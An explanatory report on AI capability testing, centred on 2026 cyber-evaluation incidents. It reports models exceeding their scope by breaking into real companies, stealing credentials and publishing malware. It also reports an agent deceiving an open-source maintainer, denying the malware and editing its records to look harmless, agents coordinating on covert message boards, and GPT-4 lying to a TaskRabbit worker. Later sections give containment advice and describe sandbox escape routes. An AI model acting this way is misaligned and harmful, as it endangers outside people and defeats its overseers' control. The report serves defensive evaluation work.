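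The simplest way to tell whether a model has had enough time is to compare its scores at several time limits. Suppose it completes 20% of tasks in one hour, 30% in four hours and 40% in 16 hours. The score is still rising by ten points each time the limit is quadrupled, so 40% is a poor estimate of the maximum. If the score had instead been 31% at both four and 16 hours, there would be little reason to allow more time.

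Long runs also create more chances for something to go wrong. If one action in 100,000 does serious harm outside the test, a run of 200 actions has a 0.2% chance of causing such harm, and a run of 20,000 has an 18% chance. A person can approve each command in a run of 200 but not in a run of 20,000. Very long runs are worth the risk when a realistic attacker would let the model work that long and the testers have an automatic way to stop it.

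### The 2023 argument over testing GPT-4

In early 2023 testers could still supervise every step. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. Its leader, Beth Barnes, explained in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that the team was testing whether the models could gain resources and evade human oversight without help. The testers told the model that it was running on a cloud server and that its goal was to gain power and become hard to shut down. They asked it for plans, then had it attempt individual steps, such as renting another server. A researcher ran each command and gave the model the result. In a phishing test, the targets were people who had agreed to take part or ARC staff playing a role.

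In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. An ARC employee relayed the messages and could have stepped in at any point. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

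The tests set off an argument on internet forums. Critics objected that ARC had used ordinary cloud servers instead of an isolated machine, and had involved a worker who did not know about the experiment. Some compared this to releasing a new strain of Ebola in an airport to see whether it would spread. Critics also doubted that human supervisors could spot a dangerous plan by a model smarter than they were. Most did not think GPT-4 itself was dangerous, but they feared that testers would use the same procedure on a later model that was.

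Defenders replied that OpenAI's staff and some customers had already been using GPT-4 for some time, under much looser supervision, and that OpenAI was about to release it to the public. If the model could have escaped by persuading an ARC employee, they argued, it would have had easier opportunities elsewhere. ARC itself thought the world faced a larger risk from underestimating models than from an accident during a test.

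The defenders were right about GPT-4, but their argument doesn't cover every later test. They assumed that the version under test was no more dangerous than the one already in use, which is false for a helpful-only model or one fine-tuned for harm. Their argument also depended on a person checking each step. The critics' fear about precedent looks better founded now that models under test have broken into real systems, as happened in 2026.

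The tests were also less thorough than the debate implied. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4, as OpenAI acknowledged, and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. Some critics added that it is too late to act once a model has demonstrated a complete escape, and that the limit should be set well below that point. Barnes's argument for caution in Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4* supports their view. Most technologies do limited damage, Barnes argued, because a person has to decide when to use them, but this constraint doesn't apply to an agent that seeks power and works without a person.

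### The hazards that Shevlane and colleagues listed

Two months after the GPT-4 tests, Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, described four hazards of testing for extreme risks. One is harm during the test itself. The paper mentions that a model could distress the workers it deals with. At worst, a badly run test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers could end with the model doing so.

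Testing can also spread the dangerous ability. Published results can show other people that an attack is possible, and the test questions can serve as training data. Attackers can use testers' methods for drawing out an ability, and anyone who steals a specially trained model gets the ability without having to develop it. A company that learns of a rival's strong results may also rush its own release. Companies may also train their models to pass known tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to pass emissions tests. Keeping some tests private reduces that temptation.

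Testing has since become more intrusive. In 2023, outside testers could not fine-tune GPT-4. Two years later, OpenAI was fine-tuning its own model to be harmful. Harm during testing has now been documented. Outside scrutiny has also grown. METR now reviews Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

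### The comparison with gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, biologists give an organism a new or stronger function, for example by enabling a flu virus to infect another species. They do this to predict outbreaks and prepare vaccines, but the altered virus could escape. Shevlane and colleagues see a parallel in AI when the work needed to produce a dangerous ability would count as research in its own right. Inventing a new way to make a highly capable general model dangerous would qualify, but fine-tuning an existing model by standard methods would not. They suggest that research of this kind may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment.

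The parallel with gain-of-function research fits best where researchers create a danger to study it, as they do with a deliberately misaligned model. The forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* describes the dilemma that researchers can't test a detector for a dangerous system without building some part of one. A reply narrows the comparison by noting that in biology the term covers functions such as transmissibility, and that nobody applies it to a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. By that standard, teaching a model to find unknown software flaws would count as gain-of-function research, but teaching it to translate would not.

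The comparison is weaker for most capability tests, because they often reveal an ability that the model already has. GPT-4 Turbo's weights did not change when its score rose from 5% to 71%. Mckernon and Shovelain object that tests are often "implicitly additive", since they supply new tools, prompts and surroundings, and a model with good scaffolding can indeed do things that the bare model can't. But if outsiders could build the same scaffolding, the danger would have arisen without the test, which only revealed it sooner.

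Evaluators can decide how far to push a capability test by asking whether outsiders could reach the same ability with what the developer plans to release. For an open-weights model, they could reach it by fine-tuning for harm, because anyone with the money can do that. For a hosted model that customers can't retrain, the same fine-tuning creates a capability that would not otherwise exist, unless someone steals the weights. Deliberately training a model to be misaligned nearly always creates something that would not otherwise exist.

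Unlike a spreading virus, which nobody can recall, a model can also be deleted if the developer holds every copy. A stolen copy works as well as the original and is easy to duplicate. Deletion also leaves behind the training data and what the team learned. A developer that trains a model to do harm should therefore track the number of copies from the start and decide in advance which records to destroy.

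Mckernon and Shovelain propose doing as much testing as possible with cooperative models. A team that wants to know whether its sandbox holds can ask a well-behaved model to try to get out, which is less risky than a hostile attempt and provides much of the same information. The team should move to less aligned models, in small steps, only when cooperative ones reveal nothing new. This approach is sensible for testing containment, although nobody can be sure beforehand that a new model is well-behaved. It works less well for testing detectors, which have to recognise real misbehaviour.

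### Companies release untested models anyway

The main reply to these worries is that skipping a test does not make a model safe. A virologist who decides against altering a virus avoids creating a new one, but a developer that skips a test still has the model and usually releases it within weeks to millions of people, some of whom will test it themselves without any precautions.

The case for testing depends on the developer being willing to delay, restrict or cancel a release because of the result. If the launch will go ahead regardless, the test adds its own risk and can at most help others prepare. The case for testing also doesn't justify every configuration. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 hosted models have a dangerous ability. A helpful-only test finds 16 of them, and one in 100 tests of a dangerous model causes an accident. Testing then stops 16 dangerous releases and causes 0.2 accidents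 on average. Now suppose fine-tuning for harm would find 18 of the 20, but one in five tests of a dangerous model would cause an accident. This would stop two more dangerous releases but cause 3.8 more accidents on average.

An accident may do less damage than the release of a dangerous model, so preventing one release could justify more than one accident. But the harsher test becomes much easier to justify if better isolation lowers its accident rate to one in 100, the same as the milder test's. It would then find two more dangerous models without causing more accidents.

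## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

The accident rates in that example are invented, but several real accidents happened in 2026 during tests of hacking ability. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real companies' systems, and in a British government test one model tried to trick a software developer into accepting malicious code. The models were working on versions of a capture-the-flag challenge, in which they must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data, the flag. The testers generally kept the classifiers off, as is usual in such tests.

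In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, the testers had told Claude Mythos Preview to try to escape from its sandbox, whereas nobody had asked the models in the other cases to leave the test.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public also uses, with safeguards. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In tests, OpenAI gives research models short, generic instructions without the production text that encourages a model to stay within bounds. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service, the same kind that agents in training had used as a message board in May.

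OpenAI had two chances to stop the tests before they harmed anyone outside the company. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and OpenAI's responders traced the activity to the test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took the service down. While restoring it, responders found that intruders had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the service, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

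On 8 July agents reached the internet again, through a previously unknown flaw in the service. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks, and found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online. On 11 July they ran their first commands on Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters of machines.

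By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had also entered four accounts on four other services. On 19 July agents read 956 entries in a store of OpenAI's own passwords and keys, although the company found no effect on its products or customer data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had shared an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their tasks would be scored.

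Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems led the company to the ExploitGym runs, and on 20 July it found credentials that matched the ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' first successful connection to the internet to establish that they had attacked another company.

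In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but the victim had already contained the attack by then. OpenAI also described the test environment as highly isolated, which is hard to reconcile with the administrator-level break-in that responders had found there on 5 July.

The choice of tasks helps explain why the agents looked for a way out. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

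This doesn't show that impossibility alone drove the agents to cheat. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. Agents also work longer on tasks they can't finish, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Hard tasks and long runs went together in ExploitGym, so their effects are difficult to separate.

### Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models

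OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, across three separate incidents, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. All six took place in environments that belonged to Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks before release. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was offline, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left an internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment to get online.

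In the most serious incident, the name of a company Irregular had invented for the challenge matched the address of a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and broke into it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model's reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

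In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

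The last incident involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 other machines and compromised one company's application. Later it found that the compromised machine had no connection with the challenge, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cyber tests the same day and identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. The earliest break-ins date from April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. They might have remained unnoticed if OpenAI's models had not attacked a company with better intrusion detection.

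Anthropic and Irregular, the tester, describe the instructions differently. Anthropic reports that its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the instructions gave the internal network addresses where the target could be found, and that nothing told the model to approach the real domain. Both accounts can be true, because telling a model where its target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. The lack of an explicit limit matters most when the target does not respond at the given address.

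### The same tester's other customers

On 29 July Irregular notified OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during a test. The models had been told, again falsely, that they were offline, and were looking for hidden information in a simulated environment. One of them mistook a real website for a fictional target with the same name. It exploited a basic weakness, and found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had found no damage beyond that site's own data.

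Meta disclosed the next day that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had compromised an outside organisation during cyber tests. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced guardrails. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's (2026) running list of such cases, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* cites a press report that the model altered the victim's internal systems, and quotes Irregular as saying the cause was exactly the same issue that Anthropic had disclosed.

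Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during one of Irregular's tests. Irregular had again given a fictional company the name of a real one. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Each time, it stopped after identifying the company as real. Google had known about the break-ins since July, as Willison notes, but did not think they warranted disclosure, because Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped on its own.

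Irregular says that these disclosures all trace back to one issue in a single test scenario. That explanation fits the cases that began with the shared name. It fits Anthropic's three incidents less well, because Anthropic reports a different fictional scenario for each, and only one involved the name. In all the cases, somebody believed that an open connection was closed. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run.

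### The UK AI Security Institute

From 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to resemble real ones. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

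AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) catalogues 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, which lasted about a day and a half, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used a second account to vouch for its own proposal. It also tried to contact people directly and get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. When someone warned publicly that the proposal contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

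GPT-5.6 Sol did less, but in a single run it reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, opened accounts with outside services and made a server hosting attack code reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no sign that anyone's computer contacted the server.

AISI found no resulting harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly gained access. AISI concedes that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff found the malicious proposal, stopped the related tests and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. By then the behaviour had been going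 on for up to three days, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself.

The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its systems, but the apparent deception alarmed the institute. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the Mythos 5 sequence the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being instructed to. AISI is not certain when, or whether, the agent understood that the person was real.

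The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped an AISI sandbox. According to Сизов's *Китайський штучний інтелект Кімі пройшов кібертестування* (2026), the American security firm Frontier Security, not AISI, ran the test, using sandbox software that AISI gives away. Kimi K3 did not try to break into other organisations. Frontier concluded that the model, which anyone can download, lacks guardrails against hacking.

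### Why the rates cannot be compared

Anthropic and AISI counted different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, and found six out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the live internet, including failed attempts, and found ten out of 122, or 8%. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but its total would be close to zero by Anthropic's measure.

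The runs also differed in how easily a model could reach real systems. Every AISI run had an open connection. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests have none, and a model in a properly sealed environment can't attack a third party even if inclined to. As a hypothetical illustration, if only 600 of the 141,006 runs had had an open connection, six incidents would be a rate of 1% among those runs. Irregular's own figure, fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, has a different denominator again.

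Comparing models within AISI's test seems more reliable. AISI breaks down the actions by model, but not the ten runs in which they occurred. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That makes 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs combined. If the ten runs with incidents had been distributed at random among the 78 runs of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol would have had at most one of them only about 2% of the time.

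That calculation wrongly treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single bad run could therefore lead to several more. A fair comparison would also require both models to have had the same mix of ranges and faulty prompts. The gap is a reason to look more closely at Mythos 5, but 21% is not a reliable estimate of its rate of misbehaviour.

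An accident can be likely even when the rate per run is low, because testers do so many runs. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, a campaign of 5,000 runs has a 19% chance of at least one break-in, and ten such campaigns together have an 88% chance.

### Comparing the causes

| Factor | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | AISI |
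|---|---|---|---|
| Route to the internet | Closed, but with an unknown flaw | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Obstacles in the task | 198 of 898 tasks that no model had solved | Targets that models sometimes could not reach | Faulty prompts that made some runs look unsolvable |
| Instructions | Short and generic | A named target and, for Claude and OpenAI's models, a false assurance of being offline | Lists of networks in and out of scope, but no rules for the internet |
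| Most serious harm | Stolen credentials, private data and code | Stolen credentials and access to a production database | None found |
| From first contact with outsiders to discovery | 11 days until the alert | About three months for the earliest cases | Up to three days |

Testers had switched off the classifiers in all the well-documented cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both believe that the safeguards on their public models would have stopped the behaviour. But testers also switched off the classifiers in a great many runs that caused no trouble, so their absence better explains why the behaviour wasn't stopped than why it began.

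A model needs a route to the internet to attack an outsider, and the three cases differ most in how that route was left open or guarded. Irregular and its customers could have found the open connection by checking for it. Someone at AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and the institute admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. OpenAI had tried to close the route, but its models got through anyway. OpenAI's case is the most worrying for future tests, even though its connection was the best guarded, because a model that can find the unknown flaws a test asks for can also find flaws in the sandbox.

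Tasks that seem impossible lead a model to look for other ways to complete them, as they do in training. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to real companies after failing to reach the intended target. But some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had all the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

Unclear scope is a less obvious source of harm. "You have no internet access" describes the environment but doesn't forbid the model from going online. If the statement is false, it gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. That is plausible for a model that stops when it recognises a real target, but Opus 4.7 recognised one and carried on.

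These attacks had other causes, but late detection determined how far they got. They are hard to notice because the traffic in a hacking test looks like an attack even when the test goes as planned. Irregular points out that existing monitoring tools flag most legitimate moves as attacks, and its own incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Better alarms would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the test continued after an alarm went off on 27 June.

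### Whether the set-up or the model was at fault

Whether the fault lies in the test set-up or in the model affects more than reputations. A tester can repair a faulty set-up, but a fault in the model is present wherever the model is used, both inside the developer's own company and by its customers.

Irregular emphasizes the test's set-up. The real website lacked several common protections and most leading models could have broken into it, so Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model. Willison made a similar point about AISI's test, calling attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" with the internet open and the classifiers off. These are good arguments about what the models were able to do, but they don't settle what the models should have done. A human tester with the same skills and the same open connection would be expected to notice that a company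 wasn't part of the test and leave it alone.

On 30 July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to a failure of operations, and of the software around the model, than to a failure of the model's alignment. It argued that its models had been told they were offline and had arguably been reasonable to take real systems for simulated ones. On 31 August, it revised this account and described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. The first was motivated reasoning. When the models saw evidence that the internet was real, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing it was not. The second was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

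The change is smaller than it first appears. In July Anthropic had already criticised how far Mythos 5 went to publish its package, and had promised more training to address this. In August it still held that the false prompt and the shared name had contributed. But it now also had to account for AISI's test, made public on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. AISI had deliberately provided the internet connection, and does not list a false assurance of being offline among the causes. Anthropic therefore could not use its main excuse from July for that case.

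OpenAI describes its models' behaviour as misaligned but says it occurred in an outlier scenario. It attributes the behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal. Each of these conditions came from OpenAI, which chose the benchmark, trained the models to persist and ran the package service. Because OpenAI made both the set-up and the models, it is hard to separate their effects. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, but still regards the deception as new and more severe than it had anticipated.

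Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and Google kept quiet about its cases until a newspaper asked. This is evidence against a suspicion, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that some commentators had of a stunt to advertise how powerful the models were.

The best evidence on whether the test set-up or the models were responsible comes from cases where one changed and the other stayed roughly the same. In Irregular's tests, which left the internet connection open for every model, Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, while Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped. That difference must come largely from the models. Mythos 5 did harm or tried to in two quite different set-ups, one where it was told there was no internet access and one where it was given access. But even the models that stopped had already broken in,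 and none of them would have reached a real company if the connection had been closed. The set-up therefore explains how the models reached real targets, while much of what they did after finding out came from their own dispositions.

These numbers are small, the tests were not designed as experiments, and Anthropic warns against reading much into three incidents. A better method is to replay a model's decisions many times while changing one feature of the environment, such as the sentence about internet access, which Anthropic had begun to do by the end of August. If Opus 4.7 still continued its attack when the prompt clearly excluded outside systems, the wording of the original prompt would explain little of its behavior.

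## Containing a capability test

The testers behind these incidents have since changed how they work. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under rules it asked every such tester to accept. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and changed them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency. The institute was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. OpenAI published an action plan for its own research machines. On 12 November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests.

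Most of this advice is voluntary. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Irregular promised a white paper on best practice in August, and its account of its own incidents already contains several lessons. Together these sources suggest a nine-step procedure, and testers have to settle most of the steps before the first run.

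### Deciding whether the test needs the internet

A tester should start without internet access and add it only if the test can't measure what it's meant to measure without it. AISI used to allow access by default in its cyber tests but now requires someone to justify it each time. If nobody can name a task that would fail without access, the test doesn't need it. Downloading tools is a weak reason, because the tester can usually download them beforehand.

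The organisations agree on the default but treat exceptions differently. AISI wants a justification. Anthropic considers whether the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. OpenAI bars high-risk workloads from any direct or indirect route to the internet and allows a cached service only for workflows that need it. AISI's and Anthropic's conditions work best together, since a test may need the internet and still be too hard to supervise.

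### Isolating the machines and keeping credentials outside

The sandbox can't be completely sealed, because the model usually runs on computers outside it. Anthropic therefore permits one connection, to the model's API, the interface that carries text to the model and returns its replies. The keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. For example, a relay can add the key to each request on its way out, so the model can't read or copy it.

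Some tasks need other credentials inside the sandbox. In *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian government advises testers to limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. Someone who steals a token that expires in an hour has to use it within that hour or steal another. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained anonymous access tokens for the internal package service that were valid for a year.

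One barrier isn't enough to contain a model that is good at breaking through barriers. According to OpenAI, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to go online. The network controls blocked that attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to reach. OpenAI's new design assumes that any single machine or service may be compromised, and puts independent barriers behind each one.

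Extra barriers are worth having when they fail independently. If each of two barriers fails once in 100 campaigns for unrelated reasons, both fail together once in 10,000. If an attacker can get around both through the same package service, the second barrier adds almost no protection. Traffic to an address that isn't permitted is a sign that isolation has failed, and so is a working password inside the sandbox that the task doesn't require.

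A sandbox can also reveal a lot to an agent that never escapes it. In April 2026 AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside access was through relays to language models, and asked it to explore. The agent identified AISI from names in the network settings and security certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of the institute's cloud systems and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. An agent with that information could write a convincing message to a member of staff, or recognise that it is in a test and change its behaviour. Testers should remove identifying names from the sandbox before they start.

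### Checking the isolation before every run

A simple check would have exposed the open connection at Irregular. From inside the sandbox, the tester tries to contact an outside server they control and checks whether anything arrives.

Anthropic requires testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model under test look for weaknesses. The model first reads the configuration, then tries to escape the sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Using the model under test makes sense because it may be able to escape a sandbox that contained last year's model.

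Models are useful for this work. Over two weeks, AISI had several of them search a staging copy of its research platform for configuration errors. They helped find a previously unnoticed error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. OpenAI is building similar automated tests of its research systems.

A model that fails to escape in 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Anthropic therefore recommends long trials, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Telling a model to escape is at least a harsher test than an ordinary run, in which most agents never try to leave.

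Names in a test scenario have to be checked repeatedly because people constantly register new domains. When Irregular designed its scenario, it looked for a real company with the same name as its fictional one and missed a little-known website. Even a thorough search would have gone out of date, so Irregular plans to recheck names before each run. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so staff will probably miss checks that rely on memory. A script that blocks each run until the checks pass would be safer.

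### Confirming that each task has a solution

A stuck model is more likely to act outside the test's permitted limits, so Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable as intended. The best evidence that a task is solvable is a known solution that works in the sealed environment on the day of the test.

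This rule is hard to follow for the most difficult tests. Some of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model has solved may have solutions that nobody has found. AISI's hardest simulated network has no planted route for a tester to try. Dropping all such tasks would remove the ones that best distinguish strong models. A tester can instead run them separately, under the tightest isolation, and let the agent end the run by reporting that it found no solution.

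Agents' behavior often shows that a task is broken. When many runs stall at the same step, or agents start asking for a missing file, the tester should suspend the task and repair it.

### Writing the scope as instructions

Each prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

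AISI did not tell its agents what they were allowed to do on the internet or instruct them not to deceive people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. OpenAI has since tested how much such instructions can help by comparing its usual prompts for research models with the prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. In some preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up reduced the tendency to attack out-of-scope systems in ExploitGym to less than 1% of its level with the usual prompts.

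That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, but the experiment changed the software along with the prompt, so the effect can't all be attributed to the wording. A prompt also can't stop a model that disregards it. The Australian guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model, and AISI holds that containment should not depend on the model's compliance with its limits. An instruction is best used to reduce the number of attempts that the other barriers have to stop.

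The prompt should also tell the model to stop and report it if a system might be real, in case the tester has made a mistake. A tester can tell that the scope has failed when the model starts reasoning about whether an unlisted company "must" be part of the exercise.

### Watching runs live, with power to stop them

Anthropic asks for a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and is given the scope of the exercise, which it needs to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If the run goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

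Some signals are clear even without that knowledge. OpenAI is adding deception-based tripwires. A typical one is a fake password that no legitimate task requires. Any attempt to use it is therefore a reliable warning, even amid a lot of other hacking.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how much they leave to people. Anthropic's rules call for the monitor to end the exercise. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts leaves the decision to staff, though the company is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

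OpenAI's own timeline supports using an automatic stop. On 11 July its agents uploaded a specially made data file to Hugging Face, and 29 minutes later Hugging Face's production credentials were on the agents' message board. On 19 July, responders began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after the first alert. In the meantime, agents had read the company's stored passwords and keys. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, but staff would still have had to act on the page.

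Automatic stops will end some legitimate runs. Suppose a campaign has 10,000 runs of 300 actions each, and the monitor wrongly flags one legitimate action in 10,000. It will end about 300 runs by mistake. At $100 a run, that wastes about $30,000, a small loss compared with a break-in. The effect on the score is a bigger problem, because the monitor may tend to stop the most inventive runs. Testers should report stopped runs separately and not count them as failures.

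The Australian government tells testers to try out their emergency shutdown. A good drill includes anything the agent may have left running elsewhere, and the shutdown has failed if any of it is still running at the end. On 26 May, agents in training had set up a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service, which deleting their sandboxes would not have removed.

### Keeping parallel runs apart

At the rate of break-ins that Anthropic found in its review, each run has a 1 in 23,500 chance of crossing the boundary. The chance that 10,000 independent runs all stay inside it is (23,499/23,500)^10,000, or about 65%, so the chance of at least one crossing is about 35%. A monitor that stops nine in ten crossings reduces the rate to 1 in 235,000 and the chance of at least one crossing in 10,000 runs to about 4%.

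The risk can be much higher when the test allows internet access. At the 8% rate in AISI's test, 100 runs are almost certain to include at least one unsanctioned action. The same monitor would lower that chance only to about 56%, so it is useful in addition to a closed network but a poor replacement for one.

The calculation also assumes that no run affects another. This is false when runs share a service where an agent that finds a way out can post it for others to use. Suppose 10,000 runs happen one after another, each has a one in 23,500 chance of finding an exit, and half of all later runs use any exit that an earlier run has posted. The chance that at least one run gets out is still 35%, but the average number that get out rises from 0.4 to roughly 900.

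Sharing also makes the monitor less reliable. If it stops nine attempts in ten and 100 agents try the same exit, the chance that it stops all of them is about one in 38,000. If the monitor doesn't recognise the method, it may miss every attempt. So when one run crosses the boundary, the tester should stop every run that shares anything with it.

Cleaning up a shared service may not be enough. After the compromise of early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the known flaws in its package service. Agents rebuilt their message board within days by writing messages in folder names. Any place where one run can write and another can read may serve as a channel between them. It is safer to give each run its own login and its own read-only copy of the software it needs, and to delete everything when the run ends.

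The internet is also a shared service, and it can connect runs in separate sandboxes. At AISI, agents in separate sandboxes found each other's notes on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. If a test needs an open internet connection, its runs should happen one at a time, and testers should clean up public accounts and files after each run. Anthropic's rules for outside testers do not separately address this, although Anthropic has retired shared services on its own systems. OpenAI plans to escalate when runs coordinate without authorisation.

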